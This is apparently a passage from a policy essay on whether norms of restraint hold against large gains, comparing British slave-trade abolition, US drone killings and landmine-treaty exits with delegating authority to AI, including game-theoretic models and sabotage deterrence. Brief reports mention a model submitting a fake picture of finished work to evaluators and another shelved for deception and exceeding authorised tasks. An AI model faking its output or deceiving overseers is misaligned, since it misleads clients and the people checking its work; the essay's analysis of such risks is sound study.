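Some historians still side with Williams, and Drescher (2011), in *Antislavery Debates*, names Selwyn Carrington and David Ryden among them. It is also unclear why so many people at the time believed the colonies were failing if they were not. The review essay suggests that older islands such as Barbados may have shaped the popular view more than the booming frontier did. But the trade figures are fairly strong evidence that Britain as a whole gave up something valuable in 1807.

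Interests probably mattered more to the abolition of slavery itself. Leon Ablan (2024) finds that members of parliament were more likely to vote for abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies that had seen revolts. The revolts reduced the value of those slaves, so their owners had less to lose. This finding does not explain why Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, or why Britain went on paying to suppress other countries' trade after it had freed its own slaves.

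### What Britain gave up

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in the campaign, mostly to disease, and that the campaign cost the country 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Over sixty years that comes to slightly more than one year's income. The table shows their breakdown of the economic cost.

| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
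|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including goods supplied to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Total as Kaufmann and Pape give it | 1.78% |

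The entries actually add up to 1.95%, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

People often misuse the total. The historian Alan Lester criticises campaigners for a naval memorial who claimed that the Royal Navy's West Africa Squadron alone consumed 2% of Britain's income. The squadron's costs are part of the smallest entry in the table, 0.05%. Most of the rest of the total is lost business, and the compensation went to slave owners.

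Lester is right about the navy. But the lost business matters to whether a norm holds when breaking it is profitable, because it is a large part of what Britain could have gained by breaking this one. It is also the hardest part to estimate. If merchants moved their ships and money into other trades, Britain lost only the difference in profit. The total also combines three policies: leaving the slave trade, freeing the slaves and policing other countries. Britain could have reversed the first without reversing the other two.

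Estimates of direct spending and deaths vary too. Eltis estimates that Britain spent about £12 million on suppressing the slave trade between 1816 and 1865, while Sullivan, in *Britain’s War Against the Slave Trade*, gives almost £40 million for the squadron's sixty years. Sullivan counts around 2,000 dead seamen. Kaufmann and Pape's higher figure also includes soldiers and officials.

The economic cost was large even if it was only half of what Kaufmann and Pape estimate. The nearest modern equivalent they found was foreign aid. Norway, the most generous donor, gave about 0.8% of its national income in aid without commercial conditions. Kaufmann and Pape know of only one clear case of a state paying this much for a moral cause, and realists can fairly take this as evidence that such cases are rare.

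### Why Britain paid

Kaufmann and Pape consider several ways to reconcile the campaign with realism. Some French and American observers suspected that morality was a cover for controlling the seas, but the West African naval bases were thousands of miles from Britain's valuable sea routes and were of little use except against slavers. Another explanation is that Britain wanted to deny competitors cheap labour once it had given up its own. By the late 1830s, though, this would mainly have raised the price of tropical goods, and almost nobody in Britain would have gained except West Indian planters, who had lost their political influence.

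Britons knew that abolition would cost them money. In a 1789 petition against the slave trade, 769 Sheffield cutlers said they expected to lose exports to Africa. The £20 million that Parliament promised slave owners in 1833 was about 5% of a year's national income, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). Officials expected to have to raise all taxes by 4% for ten years to pay it.

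Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who worshipped outside the established Church of England, formed the core of the antislavery movement. Many believed that God punished nations as well as individuals and would punish England for slavery. They also saw the planters as part of the same corrupt system as the aristocrats and bishops who restricted Dissenters' rights at home. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the Dissenters accepted high costs more to save their own country than out of concern for distant strangers.

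The Dissenters were never a majority, so they needed politicians who did not share their zeal. Politicians often form coalitions by logrolling, or voting for each other's favourite measures. The committed abolitionists in Parliament, nicknamed the Saints, would not compromise on slavery and agreed on little else, so they had nothing to trade. Instead, a party accepted the cost of the Saints' programme in return for the respectability of a popular cause, an arrangement Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll".

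Before 1807 the Saints could count on only about 30 votes in the House of Commons, while the planters and their allies had 20 to 36. But in 1791–92 about 390,000 people, just under a fifth of the adult male population, had signed petitions against the slave trade. The ruling Tories feared demands for a wider franchise much more than they feared abolition, which would mostly affect people overseas. The French Revolution delayed the ban by making every reform look dangerous. After Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, abolition became a way to show that Britain was better than France, and a coalition dominated by the more reform-minded Whigs passed it in 1807.

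The Dissenters became much more powerful in 1832, when the Great Reform Act gave many middle-class men the vote. Dissenters now made up an estimated 21% of the electorate, while the gap between the two main parties in the elections from 1835 to 1857 was only 4 to 16 percentage points. Either party could lose power by offending them. In 1841 the Whig government proposed to end the duties that protected British colonial sugar, which would have let in cheaper sugar grown by slaves. Thirty-three Whig members of parliament deserted the government, and it fell.

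But the same sugar duties also show the limits of the norm. They cost British consumers more than £5 million a year, and Parliament equalised them in 1846 after a mass campaign. Brazil and Cuba then grew much more sugar, and by the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, nearly as many as at the peak in the 1780s. British warships still patrolled the African coast, while Britain bought the sugar that sustained the slave trade.

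In Kaufmann and Pape's account, ministers did weigh their own interests, but they had a reason to give way only because many voters cared more about abolition than about cheap sugar. Lester's reading, that self-interest drove the campaign, leaves out the voters' convictions. Eisenhower similarly disliked a norm but respected it because other people believed in it. There is also some evidence that members of Parliament had convictions of their own. The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, whose work Marginal Revolution summarises, studied the votes on ending the naval patrols and found that ideology was the main factor explaining support for the patrols.

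### Who could enforce the ban

Nobody could have forced Britain to keep its own ban on the slave trade, but Britain had the world's strongest navy and could try to impose the ban on other countries. Its antislavery patrols peaked around the late 1840s, when they occupied more than 14% of the fleet.

Even so, the law limited Britain's patrols against the slave trade. In 1817 a British court ruled that the navy had no right to search foreign ships in peacetime, as *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) recounts. Britain therefore needed a treaty with each country whose ships it wanted to search, and slavers could evade the patrols by flying the flag of a country that had not signed one. One historian estimates that the patrols stopped only about 10% of the traffic.

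When suppressing the slave trade, Britain used more force against weak countries than against strong ones, as a realist would expect. Blackburn writes in *Gunboat Abolitionism* that Britain "bullied" Spain and Brazil into treaties that let British crews board their ships. Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships in 1839 and Brazilian ships in 1845 without those countries' consent. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil passed an effective ban on the trade within months. When Britain claimed a right to check ships flying the American flag, the United States objected fiercely and Britain backed down.

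Even in Brazil, force only partly explains why the slave trade ended. The country banned the trade in 1831 but did not enforce the ban, and *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* attributes its later success in enforcing it partly to a stronger Brazilian state and its leaders' own calculations. Eltis estimates that British pressure prevented the shipment of about 290,000 people, while about 2.25 million were shipped between 1811 and 1860. By this estimate, the pressure reduced the traffic by only about 11%. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with about 80% of the trade's eventual elimination. Both figures can be right, because British pressure could have had little effect for decades and still have been the main reason the trade ended.

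For most of the sixty years, Britain kept the norm while its competitors profited from breaking it. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25%, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. This counts against the idea that whoever shows restraint will soon be replaced by someone who does not. But Britain was rich, its economy was growing, and its victory at Trafalgar in 1805 had made it safer from invasion, so it could afford a loss that might have ruined a poorer country or a company with thin profits.

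### Redefining assassination

The United States did not openly abandon its norm against assassination. In 1976, after a Senate committee exposed Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) plots to kill foreign leaders, President Ford banned government employees from taking part in political assassination. President Reagan's 1981 order kept a ban but did not define "assassination". As late as July 2001, the American ambassador to Israel condemned Israel's targeted killings of suspected Palestinian militants.

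In November 2002 a CIA drone killed six suspected members of al-Qaeda in a car in Yemen. Such strikes became routine, and the American government counted 473 of them outside areas of active hostilities from 2009 to 2015. Officials argued that the strikes were self-defence in an armed conflict, not assassination.

The political scientist Simon Frankel Pratt describes the change as a norm being transformed by new practices, technology and legal interpretations. Once officials had accepted the new interpretation, they could extend it. In January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, a serving Iranian general, and the Trump administration again called the killing self-defence.

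It is hard to say how much of this was due to drones, because armed drones were just becoming available when the attacks of 11 September 2001 took place. The attacks greatly increased the perceived gain from killing terrorists, and the drones made killing them easier. The legal argument came before the policy, as a theory that treats norms as arguments would predict. An Army lawyer had written in 1989 that killing in legitimate self-defence was not assassination, but officials made little use of this argument until they had a strong reason to.

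The ban on assassination was easy to change because it was a presidential order and the president's own lawyers decided what it covered. Realists can reasonably count it as a norm that gave way to interest. The ban did not stop a large programme of killing, though it still influenced how officials justified the killings and perhaps whom they were willing to target.

### Leaving the landmine treaty

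The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make or stockpile anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. More than 160 states have joined, but Russia, China and the United States have not.

Five members of the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, border Russia and withdrew after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving in March 2025, arguing that the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Finland, whose border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long, announced in April that it also planned to leave, and its parliament approved the withdrawal by 157 votes to 18. After the six months' notice the treaty requires, the three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and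 Poland's on 20 February 2026. Poland has also announced plans to manufacture the mines again.

Ukraine's position is less clear. President Zelensky signed a decree to withdraw in June 2025, but under the treaty a state that is at war when its notice period ends remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine then announced that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide for.

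The withdrawals fit the selection argument well, because the five countries had promised to give up the mines when they saw less need for them. The withdrawals also support Mearsheimer's view that states will not keep a rule at the expense of their survival. A minefield might delay an invasion long enough for allies to arrive, and Russia was free to use the same mines.

But Norway also borders Russia, and it stayed in the treaty. Norway helped create the ban and hosted the conference that agreed on its text, so a constructivist could say the treaty had become part of how Norwegians see their country. A realist could answer that Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the Arctic, far from most Norwegians. Both explanations are plausible, and one country's choice is not enough to decide between them.

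The withdrawing governments also left openly, gave the required notice and said they would still protect civilians. A government can leave the treaty without laying mines, so the norm could still influence where and when it uses them. Most members have stayed in the treaty, but most do not expect an invasion, so their compliance is weak evidence that they would resist the same temptation.

### How the cases differ

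The table compares the gain from breaking each norm with the distribution of harm and the means of enforcement.

| Norm | Size of the gain | Who received it | Who bore the harm | Who could enforce the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British ban on the slave trade | Perhaps 1–2% of national income a year | Planters, merchants, exporters and sugar buyers | Enslaved Africans | British voters at home; the Royal Navy against weaker states |
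| American ban on assassination | Hard to measure, but leaders thought it large after 2001 | Presidents, soldiers spared dangerous raids, and a public afraid of attack | Targets and bystanders abroad | Mostly the president's own officials |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Possibly large in an invasion, small otherwise | The whole population of a threatened country | Soldiers, and civilians who step on mines years later | No one, since members may leave |

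The size of the gain does not by itself explain which restraints were kept. Britain gave up a large and fairly certain income, while Finland left the treaty for a benefit it may never need. But Finland feared losing its independence, whereas Britain was giving up only money.

Who received the gain seems to matter more. Much of the profit from slavery went to planters and merchants who had few votes in Parliament and a bad reputation. American slave owners were much richer and more powerful relative to the rest of their country, and it took a civil war to defeat them. When the gain was cheaper sugar for millions of British households, Parliament put that ahead of the campaign against slavery. The gains from drones and mines were also easy to present as protection for everybody.

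In these cases, a norm's strength did not consistently depend on whether the people it protected had political power. The victims of the drone strikes had none, and the norm was weak. But Britain abolished the slave trade even though enslaved Africans could not vote in its elections. The Dissenters believed that England itself would suffer for slavery, which gave them a reason to oppose it. Finland and Poland dropped the restraint on mines even though mines laid there would endanger their own citizens, because their governments decided that the protection was worth the risk.

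No foreign power could have made Britain, the United States or Finland keep its norm. Of the three, only Britain had a large group of voters who would punish any government that abandoned its norm. The United States had no comparable movement against drone strikes, and most Finnish politicians supported leaving the treaty.

Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, and other differences between them may matter more. But they suggest that a norm can survive even when breaking it would bring a large, lasting gain, if those who would gain most are politically weak and the norm's defenders can bring down a government. A norm against delegating decisions to AI would be harder to defend if the gains from delegating reached most voters as lower prices, as the gains did with sugar.

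## What delegating authority to AI pays, and to whom

Realists can turn the history of restraint into a forecast about AI:

1. Governments kept past restraints because breaking them was useless, too expensive or likely to bring retaliation.
2. The norms therefore added nothing.
3. Delegating authority to AI pays, and nobody threatens to retaliate against those who do it.
4. A norm against delegation will therefore fail.

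Fear of retaliation may have been enough to prevent a nuclear strike, but it does not follow that the norm added nothing. A man who can't leave a room because his leg is broken may also be locked in. The norm might have been enough too, or it might have been worthless. The claim about why governments kept past restraints is also too sweeping, since Britain gave up a profitable slave trade that no foreign power could have made it abandon.

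A weaker conclusion is still justified. Few leaders had much to gain from a nuclear strike, whereas a norm against delegation would have to hold against a large and lasting gain. The nuclear record is therefore little reason for optimism or pessimism about that norm, so realists have to base most of their forecast on the claim that delegation is advantageous.

### Rivalry and new technology

Military-economic adaptationism gives one reason to expect a large gain. It is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes societies more than they shape it. Under this theory, people choose which technologies to use, but those whose choices make them weaker tend to lose wars or customers, and the survivors copy the winners. Over time, competition therefore pushes societies towards the technologies that help them win.

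The theory predicts what happens to large groups better than what happens in individual cases. One bank can keep human loan officers because its directors value them, but whether most banks still have loan officers in thirty years depends more on whether such banks keep their customers. Competition can also leave a lot of room to forgo profit, as it did for Britain, which stayed rich while its rivals profited from slavery. And customers may care about more than price. If enough of them refused to borrow from a bank where no human made the decisions, the bank that delegated would fail.

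Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, test whether rivalry between states makes them adopt technology faster. They start from the fact that new technology usually has powerful opponents, including established firms that lobby against it and workers who fear for their jobs. A government that feels safe from foreign rivals may find it easiest to give in to these opponents, while one that feels threatened has a reason to overrule them. In 1931 Stalin said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten or "go under."

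Milner and Solstad measured how quickly nearly 160 countries took up twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, between 1820 and 2008. They compared this with how much of the world's population, military forces, steel production and energy use was concentrated in a few states, because they expect rivalry to be weaker when power is more concentrated. On average, use of a new technology per person grew by 4.26% a year. When power was one standard deviation less concentrated, a fairly ordinary variation, use grew by about 5.6% a year. Over twenty years, use would roughly triple at the higher rate and slightly more than double at the average rate. Changes in concentration also tended to come before changes in adoption, which makes it less likely that the technology caused the rivalry.

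This is good evidence that rivalry speeds up adoption, but weaker evidence that states can't refuse a useful technology. The twenty technologies are in the study because many countries ended up using them, so it can show why states adopted them sooner or later, but not how often states decide to do without one. Adopting a technology is also different from giving it authority, since a country can lay thousands of miles of track while people still decide where the trains go.

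Two other details in the study favour restraint. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate that lobbying accounts for half the variation in how far technologies spread, so people who stand to lose from a profitable technology can slow it considerably even without a norm. With delegation, those people include managers and officials, who are unusually well placed to obstruct it. Milner and Solstad also think their theory may apply less well to the most advanced technology, because a few leading states can cooperate to keep it from others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology. Advanced AI may be another exception.

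### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI and reaches a much grimmer conclusion. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people, who not only vote and choose what to buy but also do the work. For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to labour. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, people lose wages and the power to strike. A government funded by taxes on AI companies also has less reason to care what its citizens want.

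Each step can be an ordinary business decision, and none requires an AI system that seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investments and suppliers, so a company that insists on strict human oversight will lose business to one that doesn't. Employing people also involves minimum wages, safety rules and income tax, which mostly don't apply to AI systems.

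Some of these steps would be hard to reverse. Once people expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it, and eventually few people can take the work back. The companies that profit can also use their money to influence the rules.

The first company to delegate authority to AI keeps most of the saving. When its rivals follow, competition forces them all to pass much of the saving on to customers as lower prices, and each company then has to keep delegating to stay in business. People may get richer throughout, even as their share of economic decisions shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities. Supporters of a norm against delegation would have to persuade people to give up lower prices now to avoid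 a loss they have not yet felt.

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* objects that Kulveit and colleagues never show that enough AI systems would collude against humans, and expects many separately owned systems to keep each other in check. But their argument doesn't depend on collusion. Companies that drop human oversight to undercut each other are competing, and more competitors would probably increase the pressure to do so. Marginal Revolution also asks when humans were ever in control. This objection is stronger, because nobody has ever steered the world economy as a whole. But particular people decide who gets a loan or a hospital bed, and they could lose that power.

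A more serious gap is that the argument assumes human oversight costs a company more than it saves, which is true only if the AI makes few expensive mistakes.

### How much work AI systems can do

The best-known measure of how well AI systems do paid work is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It uses 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork, had already completed. The projects include architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

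In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put the newer Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%. Part of the improvement up to July came from a better set-up, in which a second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for correction. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times that of the other models, for work that a freelancer might do for $200.

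Trying an AI first saves clients money only if it succeeds often enough to cover the cost of the attempts and checks. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, an AI attempt costs $50 and checking the result costs $20. A client tries the AI first and hires the freelancer if it fails. The table shows the average cost per project at each of the three success rates.

| Success rate | Average cost of trying AI first |
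|---|---|
| 2.5% | $265 |
| 16.1% | $238 |
| 41.3% | $187 |

With these invented prices, trying the AI first saves money only when it succeeds more than 35% of the time. A client who considered only price would have hired freelancers in July and switched to AI by November. An observer in July might have mistaken the client's choice for loyalty to human workers.

The same models do less well by the standards of an ordinary workplace. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in its title, met Epoch's standard for an employee. An AI that does about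 two-thirds of a job properly can be very useful, but a person has to find and fix the rest.

### Doing the work and making the decisions

None of these figures measures authority. In the Remote Labor Index, a person decides what to commission, writes the brief and judges the result. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required dealing with people or whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. But dealing with people and waiting to see how a decision turns out are a large part of being in charge. If an agent draws excellent plans for a house, the client still decides whether to build it. The 41.3% is therefore not the share of decisions that AI could take over.

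A system can also have authority without being good at the job. If a school lets a mediocre system assign pupils to classes and no teacher can change the result, the system has the effective power to decide.

When an AI does the work well, people are more tempted to let it make the decision too. Suppose a freelancer spends 11.5 hours on a project and the client spends one hour checking it. The check takes 8% of the total time. If an AI agent does the same project in half an hour, the check takes two-thirds of the total, and a client in a hurry will be tempted to shorten or skip it. The evidence about tasks therefore gives realists some support, but only indirectly, because a company might save a great deal by automating the work and very little more by giving up the final decision.

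### Unreliable systems

Mistakes are a reason to keep a human in charge, but that reason weakens as an AI system makes fewer of them. Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to settle claims, and each wrong decision costs the company $1,000. A person can review a claim for $20 and catches every mistake. If the system gets 4% of claims wrong, review prevents an average of $40 in losses per claim, so the insurer keeps it. If the system gets 1% wrong, review prevents only $10 in losses, and the insurer gains an average of $10 per claim by dropping it.

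AI systems can't yet do this checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety, which helped develop the Remote Labor Index, tried replacing its human evaluators with AI. According to 新智元, the AI evaluators overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of the finished object. An evaluator could detect this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

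Unreliability can also make a developer hold back. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. These faults are serious enough in a system that might make decisions for a company that a developer could refuse to release it out of commercial prudence alone. The restraint was also brief, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

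Realists would recognise this kind of restraint, because self-interest is enough to explain why the insurer keeps human reviewers. The insurer may drop them when the technology improves.

AI is improving quickly. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that AI still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. That could weaken the case for human review. If mistakes are rarer, each review prevents less harm, and if they are also subtler, reviewers need more time to find them and will miss more.

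Review should stay worthwhile longest where a single mistake could do enormous damage. If a wrong decision would cost $10 million, a $20 review that always caught mistakes would be worth paying for until the system made fewer than one mistake in 500,000 decisions. Showing that a system was that reliable would take a very long record, so a cautious organisation has good reason to keep the review.

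However, a company mainly cares about mistakes that it has to pay for. An insurer that wrongly rejects a valid claim may save money unless the customer complains. An employer that rejects a good applicant will probably never find out. Unreliability is therefore a much weaker reason for restraint when the mistakes hurt someone else, and a company can ignore it even if the technology doesn't improve.

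### Leaders who want to stay in charge

People in power also have selfish reasons to keep it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay its author calls very rough, asks why the dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost control themselves. The author assumes that developers have solved the alignment problem, so truthful AI advisers could warn these leaders. The leaders are few enough to make a deal, and they would interact repeatedly, so each could respond if another broke it. Humans would also still own the AI companies and could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves.

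The author concludes that the total disempowerment of humanity is unlikely if AI is well aligned, and roughly guesses that it is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. By contrast, Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, because companies and states would still face pressure to replace people.

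The author's objection to the realist forecast rests on a realist assumption. If leaders care above all about power, they won't give it away for slightly higher profits. But this explains only why they would keep their own authority. A president who would never let an AI system decide whether to go to war may gladly let one decide who gets disability benefits. A chief executive may replace hundreds of managers with a system that reports directly to the chief executive. Selfish leaders could therefore allow a great deal of delegation below them, and the author accepts that this could leave a small group of people with most of the power.

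The objection also depends on how many leaders there are. Later in the essay, the author imagines about twenty leading AI companies, several competing groups of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AI systems for sale. In this scenario, owners who insist on truthful systems lose ground to those who don't, and people adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. The author finds this version more convincing than expected. Marginal Revolution suggests that ownership of AI will be fairly decentralised, partly because people can already copy the Chinese model DeepSeek very cheaply. If that is right, a small elite is less likely to control everything, but it is harder for a few leaders to agree to hold back.

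The author also objects that people can deal with gradual disempowerment as it happens, because by then they will understand it better and have powerful AI to help. This is reasonable for decisions that are easy to reverse. It is less reassuring if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people will stop learning the skills they would need.

Self-interest may not keep restraining leaders as AI improves. A leader whose judgement is worse than the system's gets worse results by overruling it, and one who stops overruling it has in effect delegated the decision. The essay favours this if the system is well aligned, and compares leaving big decisions to humans at that point to leaving them to a ten-year-old. So a leader's selfish reason for holding back is mainly fear that the system will do something the leader doesn't want. A leader who trusts the system has much less reason to hold back, whether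 or not the trust is justified.

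## The missing retaliation behind a norm against delegation

A country that uses a nuclear weapon against a nuclear power can expect to lose its own cities in retaliation. If a bank lets an AI system decide who gets a loan, it can expect its rivals to do the same, but this doesn't punish the first bank, which keeps its cheaper loan department.

Retaliation in kind works when each side can harm the other by the same act. For example, an army that kills prisoners puts its own captured soldiers at risk. Delegation usually creates no such risk. If Germany's tax office let an AI system settle every appeal, France could not punish Germany by doing the same, because that would mostly affect French taxpayers.

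A rival that responds by delegating too does remove the first mover's lead. Once other banks delegate, the first bank has to pass most of its saving on to borrowers, but it has no reason to regret delegating. Copying can hurt more in a military rivalry, since two armies whose weapons can open fire without a human order may both be less safe than before. So how well the prospect of being copied deters delegation depends on how bad it is for the delegators when everyone delegates.

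### A repeated game

Suppose two rivals decide every year whether to keep a restraint on delegation. Each receives R in every year that both keep it. If one breaks it, the breaker receives T that year. The other then delegates too, neither ever returns to the restraint, and each receives L in every later year. Game theorists call the threat of such permanent retaliation a grim trigger.

The discount factor, δ, is the value of a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. In *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), it is also the chance that the two sides will still be dealing with each other in the next round. If each round lasts a year and δ is 0.8, their dealings have a 20% chance of ending each year and last five years on average.

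Keeping the restraint forever is worth R/(1 − δ), while breaking it now is worth T + δL/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − L)

The numerator is what the breaker gains in the first year, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls once the rival copies it. The table shows the results when T is 5 and R is 3.

| L, the yearly payoff when both delegate | Penalty in each later year | Lowest δ at which restraint holds | Average length of dealings at that δ |
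|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.5 | 2 years |
| 2.5 | None | 0.8 | 5 years |
| 3 | None | No δ below 1 is enough | – |
| 4 | None | No δ below 1 is enough | – |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 years |

When L is 1, mutual delegation is bad for both rivals, and even fairly impatient ones will hold back. When L is 3, mutual delegation is as good for them as mutual restraint, so a rival that breaks the norm gains 2 in the first year and loses nothing in later years. When L is 4, both prefer mutual delegation to mutual restraint, so they have no dilemma with each other. The norm could then only protect people outside the game, such as loan applicants or employees.

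That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes reciprocity will enforce the norm. Neither bank cares about the other's loan applicants the way an army cares about its captured soldiers.

An outside penalty can replace the missing retaliation. If L is 4 and an outside enforcer takes 2 from a delegator in every later year, the delegator keeps 2, and restraint holds for any δ of at least 0.67. The penalty has to exceed 1 to sustain restraint, however patient the rivals are. If the enforcer catches only half of all delegators, a penalty of 2 has an expected value of 1, which is too low to deter delegation.

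Slow detection also weakens the penalty. If a breach goes unnoticed for three years, the breaker collects 5 each year, and the required δ rises from 0.67 to about 0.87. Such delays are realistic because an official who signs whatever the system proposes can look just like one who has checked the proposal and agrees with it.

The people who decide may also be less patient than their organisation. A company might be expected to last another fifty years, but a chief executive with a 40% chance of leaving each year has a δ of at most 0.6, unless they care about what happens to the company after they leave.

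### When the delegator loses control

So far, delegating has always brought a gain in the first year. It might not if the system does something its owner can't undo. Suppose losing control would reduce the delegator's payoff by 10, and the chance of this is 20% a year. The expected loss is 2 a year, so T falls from 5 to 3 and L from 4 to 2. Delegating then gains nothing even while the rival holds back, and it leaves the delegator worse off by 1 a year once the rival copies it. If the chance were any higher, delegating would be a loss from the first year, and self-interest would be enough to sustain the restraint even if no rival responded.

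*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) analyses a similar choice facing two countries. Each can develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks, at a normal pace or faster with less attention to risk. The game is about speed, but letting AI systems do the research would be one way to go faster.

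The country that develops AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still has a chance x of being first. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c from accidents, misuse or war. Accelerating alone pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

For example, suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, so that the left side is 2. If c is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but if both accelerate, each gets 5 instead of the 6 it would have received if both had held back.

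If c is 3, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because it would get 6 instead of 5. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it should accelerate too, because it would get 3 instead of 1. It will bear the shared cost either way, so it may as well try to come first. The countries no longer need to punish each other, but each needs good evidence of what the other is doing, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification.

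They also make the large assumption that both countries agree about the risk. In the earlier example, an actor who puts the chance of losing control at 10% instead of 20% expects a T of 4 and an L of 3, and will delegate. If twenty companies face the same choice, the one that worries least will probably delegate first. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* describes work by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who used game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence is even more dangerous than the nuclear race was. Such an argument can restrain governments only if they believe it and expect their rivals to believe it.

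In a repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' game, AGI could arrive in any round and end the game. The more likely it is to arrive soon, the fewer rounds are likely to remain in which to punish a country that accelerates. The threat of punishment is therefore weakest just before AGI arrives, when it may matter most. When a bank or ministry slowly delegates authority to AI, no such event ends the game, but the worst effects may come after the people who chose to delegate have retired.

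### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a more forceful substitute for retaliation, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that states will sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatens to give the rival overwhelming power, and that the prospect of sabotage can deter such projects. The sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate to cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres.

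Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, not on retaliating afterwards as mutual assured destruction does, despite the similar name. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A state doesn't need to admit to the sabotage, because the risk of losing a project can deter a developer even if the developer doesn't know who would attack.

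Their main example of a project worth sabotaging is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. That would be delegation on a very large scale, so MAIM is probably the closest thing to nuclear deterrence that a norm against delegation has. But it would deter only a few kinds of delegation, because states would not attack a company for something like automating insurance claims.

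Even for AI research, the punishment may be too small. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND: a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or refuses and suffers sabotage. In the repeated game, this is like a breaker who gains 2 if the sabotage fails and returns to R if it succeeds. The breaker loses nothing by trying, so the attempt is always worth making. If a sabotaged attempt wastes an investment worth 1, sabotage has to succeed at least two-thirds of the time to deter it. Nuclear retaliation can deter at much lower odds because it destroys far more than the attacker hoped to gain.

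Sabotage may not succeed so often. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from a research institute that favours halting the development of advanced AI, points out that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises the essay's author had seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed development but never stopped it.

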